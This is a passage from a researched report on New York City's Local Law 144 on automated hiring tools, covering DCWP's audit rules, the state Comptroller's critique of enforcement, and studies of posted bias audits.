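Under the final rule, an employer that has used a tool may rely on an audit of other employers' data only if it also gives the auditor its own data. An employer that has never used the tool may rely on an audit that uses only other employers' data.

Center for Democracy & Technology staff noticed that the draft did not say what the auditor must do with the employer's contribution, and DCWP added only that it was for the auditor's "use and consideration". Even if the auditor includes every record, a small contribution may have little effect on the results for a large pool. Suppose an employer adds its records of 100 men and 100 women to a pool, bringing the total to 10,000 of each. The tool selected 40 of this employer's men and none of its women, but 40% of each sex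 in the rest of the pool. The pooled impact ratio for women is 0.99.

The Center wanted employers to use all of their own data, add other companies' data only as needed for a meaningful result, and show the two separately. DCWP did not adopt these limits. In one of its examples, an employer with three years of data, enough for its own audit, may instead choose an audit that pools its data with other companies'. This allows an employer whose own figures look bad to publish the pooled figures instead.

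ADP, whose products many employers share, defended pooling employers' data. It said separate audits would duplicate work and the cost would fall hardest on small and medium-sized businesses. Pooling also helps statistically, because a firm that hires ten people a year can't learn much from its own records. That justifies pooling for small employers, but not for an employer with three years of adequate data.

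DCWP resisted the Chamber's request to make test data the default in audits that vendors arrange. The Chamber had argued that historical records were often scattered among several companies, and sharing them raised privacy concerns and could help a vendor's competitors. The Institute for Workplace Equality, an employers' association, asked how much historical data was enough to rule out test data, but DCWP did not give a number.

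### How can the median hide a gap?

For tools that score candidates, the first draft required auditors to divide each group's average score by the highest group's average. The result depended on the scoring scale. If two groups average 50 and 40 points, the ratio is 0.80, but adding 100 points to everyone's score raises it to 0.93 without changing anyone's place in the ranking. TruEra had recommended a comparison based on the median instead, and DCWP adopted one in December.

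The new scoring rate ignores how far above the median anyone scored, which matters if the employer interviews only the best. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women:

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
| In the top 20 | 16 | 4 | 0.25 |

The audit would show perfect equality, but an employer that interviewed the top 20 would meet four times as many men as women. Credo AI raised this problem with DCWP in January 2023, noting that employers rarely select everyone above the median. It proposed that auditors also report ratios at the 75th, 90th and 95th percentiles, which they could calculate from the same data. DCWP did not require these additional ratios.

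*Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) tested the measure on real scores. The researchers, from the London company Holistic AI, had data on 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company that used a cut-off of 50 points out of 100. They checked each of the ten models the recruitment company had trained for gaps by gender and by ethnicity, making 20 comparisons. They used the four-fifths rule because the city had set no threshold.

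In 16 comparisons, the median and the company's actual cut-off flagged the same groups. In three others, the median missed a ratio that was below 0.80 at the cut-off, and in one it flagged a gap that the cut-off did not produce. One of the three misses was trivial, with a ratio of 0.80 at the median and 0.79 at the cut-off. In another, candidates of two or more races had a ratio of 0.85 at the median but 0.75 at the cut-off.

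The same data also show why DCWP was right to abandon averages. For Black candidates scored by that last model, the ratio was above four-fifths using averages (0.84) but well below it at the median (0.72) and at the cut-off (0.70).

Filippi and colleagues proposed calculating the impact ratio at every possible cut-off, then reporting both the average ratio and the proportion of cut-offs at which it reached 0.80. They accepted that this was unnecessary if the auditor knew which cut-off the employer would use. The final rule already covers the simplest such case, because auditors calculate an ordinary selection rate for tools that select candidates themselves. The median matters for tools that give recruiters a list of scores and let them choose, and those recruiters are likely to start with the highest scores.

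### Which changes mattered most?

The new definition of an independent auditor strengthened the audits more than any other change after the first draft. Without it, S.T.O.P.'s complaint about companies and "whatever audits they invent" would have been much closer to the truth. The rules on historical data also helped, because they stopped employers with adequate records from choosing more flattering test data. Replacing averages with the median was an improvement too, despite the median's blind spot. In response to requests from BABL AI and the Center for Democracy & Technology, DCWP also made employers publish the number of applicants behind each scoring rate, so readers can see when a ratio is based on only a few people.

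Letting auditors exclude groups that make up less than 2% of the data weakened the audits somewhat. In DCWP's example, an auditor could omit the ratio for the 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, the only ratio below 0.80. But Schwarz had also asked for guidance on groups too small to give reliable figures, and readers can calculate the missing ratio from the rates the employer must still publish.

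No such remedy exists for the narrow definition of "substantially assist". DCWP did most of the narrowing in its first draft, when it replaced the Council's open phrase with three restrictive tests, and then narrowed the definition further by deleting "or modify". The broader definition of the technology restores only a little of the lost coverage, because the law still covers a tool only if it also meets one of those tests. On balance, the rules weakened the law even though they improved the audits, because a better audit doesn't help an applicant whose employer decides that its software doesn't need one.

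## How well has the law been enforced?

DCWP barely enforced Local Law 144 in its first two years. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged its system for enforcing the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Cahn had predicted in 2021 that the city would not be able to enforce the law.

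Timko and Schmidt describe the state's review more fully in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They wrote it for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and gains business if employers expect stricter enforcement. The state auditors interviewed staff at DCWP, the city's Office of Technology and Innovation and the Commission on Human Rights. They also read DCWP's procedures, tested its complaint system and rechecked its review of 32 companies that had posted bias audits. They searched federal employment cases and consumer complaints for employers and vendors that DCWP might have missed.

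### Why did so few people complain?

DCWP mostly investigates only after receiving a complaint, so enforcement depends on complaints reaching it. The state auditors called 311, the city's hotline for information and complaints, with test complaints about hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that 75% of these calls never reached DCWP. Operators often sent callers to other agencies, and one told the caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The city did not log most of the calls as complaints about hiring tools. DCWP's website had no explicit instructions for making such a complaint, and the department's records often omitted a complaint's subject or outcome.

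Six months before the Comptroller's report, DCWP's commissioner told the City Council that the department had not received a significant number of complaints about the law. *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025) contains no figures for complaints, investigations or fines. Mayuga described an "education-first approach" and said the department had held roundtables with auditors, business groups and civil rights advocates, and had told community organisations and other agencies about the law. The state auditors thought this outreach was minimal and criticised DCWP for never finding out why complaints were so rare.

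A low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers were complying, because applicants usually find out about a tool only from the employer's notice. An employer that wrongly decides the law does not cover its tool has no reason to send a notice, so its applicants are unlikely to complain even though they have strong grounds to do so.

### One violation or seventeen?

DCWP reviewed the bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state auditors then looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which neither DCWP nor a court has confirmed. These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies posted the results. One company could account for several of the potential violations, so the count does not show how many companies broke the law.

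The state auditors blamed the gap on how DCWP had carried out its review. According to DLA Piper, the department decided whether companies had broken the law without using its "Enforcement Workbook" for such cases or consulting the technology office, though both were available. Mayuga had told the Council that her department was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination, which makes its failure to ask for help harder to excuse.

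DCWP had taken the 32 names from publications by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which had been collecting posted audits, so all of these companies had already published something. Even a perfect review would have missed employers that used a covered tool and published nothing, which is a more serious violation than publishing a badly prepared summary.

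### What did DCWP agree to change?

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is a weak defense because it had made little effort to look for violations. It also said it did not have the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. This is somewhat persuasive, because Mayuga had testified that the de Blasio administration gave the department no new resources for a law outside its usual field.

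The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, training for staff across its divisions and a record of each complaint from arrival to outcome. It also agreed to consult the technology office, review bias audits more thoroughly and monitor whether employers renew them each year. It would use interviews, demonstrations of the tools and reviews of system documents in its investigations.

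But DCWP refused to research why it received so few complaints or to create a process for finding unreported violations. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the state auditors had found, although it said it might look at some. The changes DCWP accepted should help applicants who already suspect a violation, but they do little about violations that applicants don't notice.

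### Why doesn't a missing audit prove a violation?

Researchers had run into the same difficulty within months of the law's start. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices in October and November 2023. To choose the employers, the researchers combined those that had hired recent Cornell graduates, the country's 100 top-ranked internship providers, and the employers from their own pilot study. They then removed businesses far from New York and drew 391 at random from the 511 that remained.

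Each student spent up to 30 minutes per employer, searching its website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed as a job seeker might. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask what the students had missed.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs in the city | 124 | 4 | 1 |
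| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Fewer than one employer in twenty had posted an audit, and only 11 had posted both an audit and a notice. The true rate among employers of this kind may have been lower, because the researchers added 14 employers whose audits had already been found in the pilot study. However, the students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices sent only to applicants. The sample also favoured employers that hire graduates for professional jobs.

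These figures are not a compliance rate, because under DCWP's narrow definition each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance": an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is obeying the law or breaking it. They listed seven possible explanations, which have different legal consequences:

| Why a search might find nothing | Is the employer breaking the law? |
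|---|---|
| It does not use an automated tool | No |
| It has decided that its tool is not covered | Only if it is wrong |
| It sends notices by email or post | Not by doing so, but it must still put the audit summary online |
| It has posted the documents where they are hard to find | Possibly, because the summary must be clear and conspicuous |
| It has never heard of the law | Yes, if its tool is covered |
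| It is using a covered tool while looking for an auditor | Yes |
| It is using a covered tool but hiding the audit to reduce legal risk | Yes |

Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used automated tools elsewhere but had avoided using them for New York City jobs in order to comply. The law has changed such an employer's behaviour, but its website looks the same as that of an employer that ignores the law.

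Some evidence suggests that employers hide bad results. Several auditing firms interviewed for a companion study said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also knew of an employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.80, though the employer may have stopped using the tool. A lawyer could reasonably advise that a city fine is cheaper than handing evidence to a plaintiff or the EEOC. If many employers take that advice, the published audits will make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

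Wright and colleagues blamed the law for much of this, writing that it gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. According to Timko and Schmidt, the state auditors disagreed and concluded that the law allowed DCWP to enforce it proactively but the department rarely did. DCWP's review of the 32 companies supports the auditors' reading, since the department had picked those companies from published research. The narrow definition still makes violations hard to prove, but DCWP can at least ask employers to show how they use a tool.

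### What do the published audits reveal?

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) present the largest collection of posted audits in *Auditing the Audits*. The team included staff of the ACLU, which has campaigned on discrimination in hiring software, but it published its data and code for others to check. It searched for about 18 months and found 44 reports covering 116 audits, each for a particular tool and position. Only 31 organisations, including some vendors, had posted them. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a posted audit, although an industry survey found that more than 98% used software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap may reflect some evasion but does not measure it.

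In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.80, the federal rule of thumb for adverse impact. Every low ratio involved race, either alone or combined with sex. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's, and the rest showed no clear pattern.

Wright and colleagues had found much better results, with only nine of 386 ratios below 0.80. The two results are less contradictory than they look, because Wright's team counted individual ratios and Gerchick's counted audits with at least one low ratio. The 13 distinct reports in the earlier study had about 30 ratios each, so a report could contain a low ratio and still have nearly all its ratios at or above 0.80.

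#### The applicants missing from the figures

The ratios leave out applicants who do not state their race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the audits lacked this information for some applicants, and that several audits left out far more applicants than they counted.

To see how much this could matter, the researchers worked out the lowest and highest selection rate that a group could have if all the unknown applicants belonged to it:

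lowest rate = selected ÷ (applicants + unknown)

highest rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

They then divided both by the reported rate of the most selected group. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. The published ratio for women is 1.00. If those 50 were all women the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 50 out of 150, or 33%, and their ratio would be 0.67. If they were all women it selected, the ratio would be 1.33.

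By this method, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.80. The researchers acknowledged that this is an extreme case, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the share fell to 28%. The calculation shows that a ratio well above 0.80 may mean little if the auditor left out a large part of the applicant pool, but it does not show that the tools were biased.

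#### Whose hiring do the figures describe?

Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, 16% used test data, and the researchers could not identify the source for the remaining 9%. Some of the test data could not have revealed bias in real hiring. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and another set of test data gave every group the same selection rate.

Employers may pool their historical data for an audit, and readers usually could not tell how much of an employer's own data was in the audit on its website. Audits of HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to share results from the same underlying analyses. DCI had carried out all of the audits in which the researchers saw such repetition. The rules allow shared audits, so the repetition is not evidence of wrongdoing.

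Other faults would have been easy for a regulator to find. In 86% of the audits, the researchers could not identify the date the employer began using the tool, which they read the law as requiring. And 54% had at least one impact ratio above 1.00, which should be impossible if the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. Auditors had often left some groups out when choosing the comparison group. Errors this common make it plausible that the state auditors found 17 potential violations where DCWP had found one.

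The researchers found a 2024 follow-up to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The other employers may have missed their annual audit, stopped using the tool, or posted the new audit elsewhere. Several employers had replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, so anyone who had not saved a copy could no longer compare the two years.

A posted audit can therefore show that a tool produced unequal results for the applicants in the audit's data, which is a good reason to investigate. It rarely shows whether the employer that posted it discriminated, because the data may come from other companies and the employer may use a different cut-off score. Some companies claimed far more than their audits could show. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not give the number of applicants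 in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

People in the auditing business also complain about the data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, collected audits done under the law while building software to automate them. They listed data requirements, data reliability, the range of demographic groups and the impact ratio itself among the main difficulties. Both work for Eticas.ai, which makes the software, so they have an interest in presenting compliance as a technical problem that a product can help solve. Their concern about reliability is still well founded, because software can't recover the race or sex of an applicant who never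 gave it.

### Has enforcement changed under Sam Levine?

Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over DCWP in January 2026 under the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and has made the department much more aggressive. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes a settlement of more than $5 million with food delivery platforms and a lawsuit to shut down the delivery company Motoclick. A new data research division later helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for delivery workers, according to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*.

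These cases concerned delivery workers' pay and the fees that companies charged them, not hiring software. In another case, DCWP won a judgment against an employment agency that included over $2.2 million in civil penalties. Local Law 144 also covers employment agencies, but this case concerned illegal placement fees that the agency had charged job seekers. Gibson Dunn's survey of Levine's first months does not mention Local Law 144.

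Much less enforcement has been documented under the law itself. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025. The state auditors, who had access to DCWP's staff and files, described enforcement actions as rare and found that the department had not followed up to make sure employers fixed the problems. Timko and Schmidt describe those actions without naming an employer or mentioning a fine.

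DCWP is now better equipped to enforce the law. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) says that the department has more money and staff and that algorithmic decision-making is one of Levine's early priorities. It advises companies to make an inventory of their automated employment decision tools before DCWP contacts them. This is a law firm's forecast of risk, and law firms attract clients with such warnings. Still, Mayuga's explanation that the department lacked resources is becoming harder to rely on.

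DCWP Commissioner Levine may not think a law like Local Law 144 is the best use of his department's resources. In *DCWP Commissioner Levine Delivers Remarks at the California Law Review*, Levine (2026) rejected the idea that the answer to large imbalances of power is "more disclosure or so-called transparency tools". He was talking mainly about companies that use personal data to set prices and wages, and accepted that transparency and algorithmic accountability could be part of the response. But he preferred simple rules such as a minimum rate of pay, which a company must meet whatever its algorithm calculates. Local Law 144 sets no such minimum for hiring tools and relies heavily on disclosure.

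He also called for "vigorous enforcement", and The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported in October that his strategy for AI emphasised enforcing existing laws. If that includes Local Law 144, the most useful change would be to end DCWP's refusal to look for unreported violations. The department could start with large employers that advertise jobs in the city but have not posted an audit, asking which tools they use and how much weight they give the results.

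In Local Law 25 of 2026, *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), the New York City Council ordered a study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. If the researchers rely on posted audits to find the employers that use these tools, they will miss every employer that has decided the audit law doesn't cover its tool.
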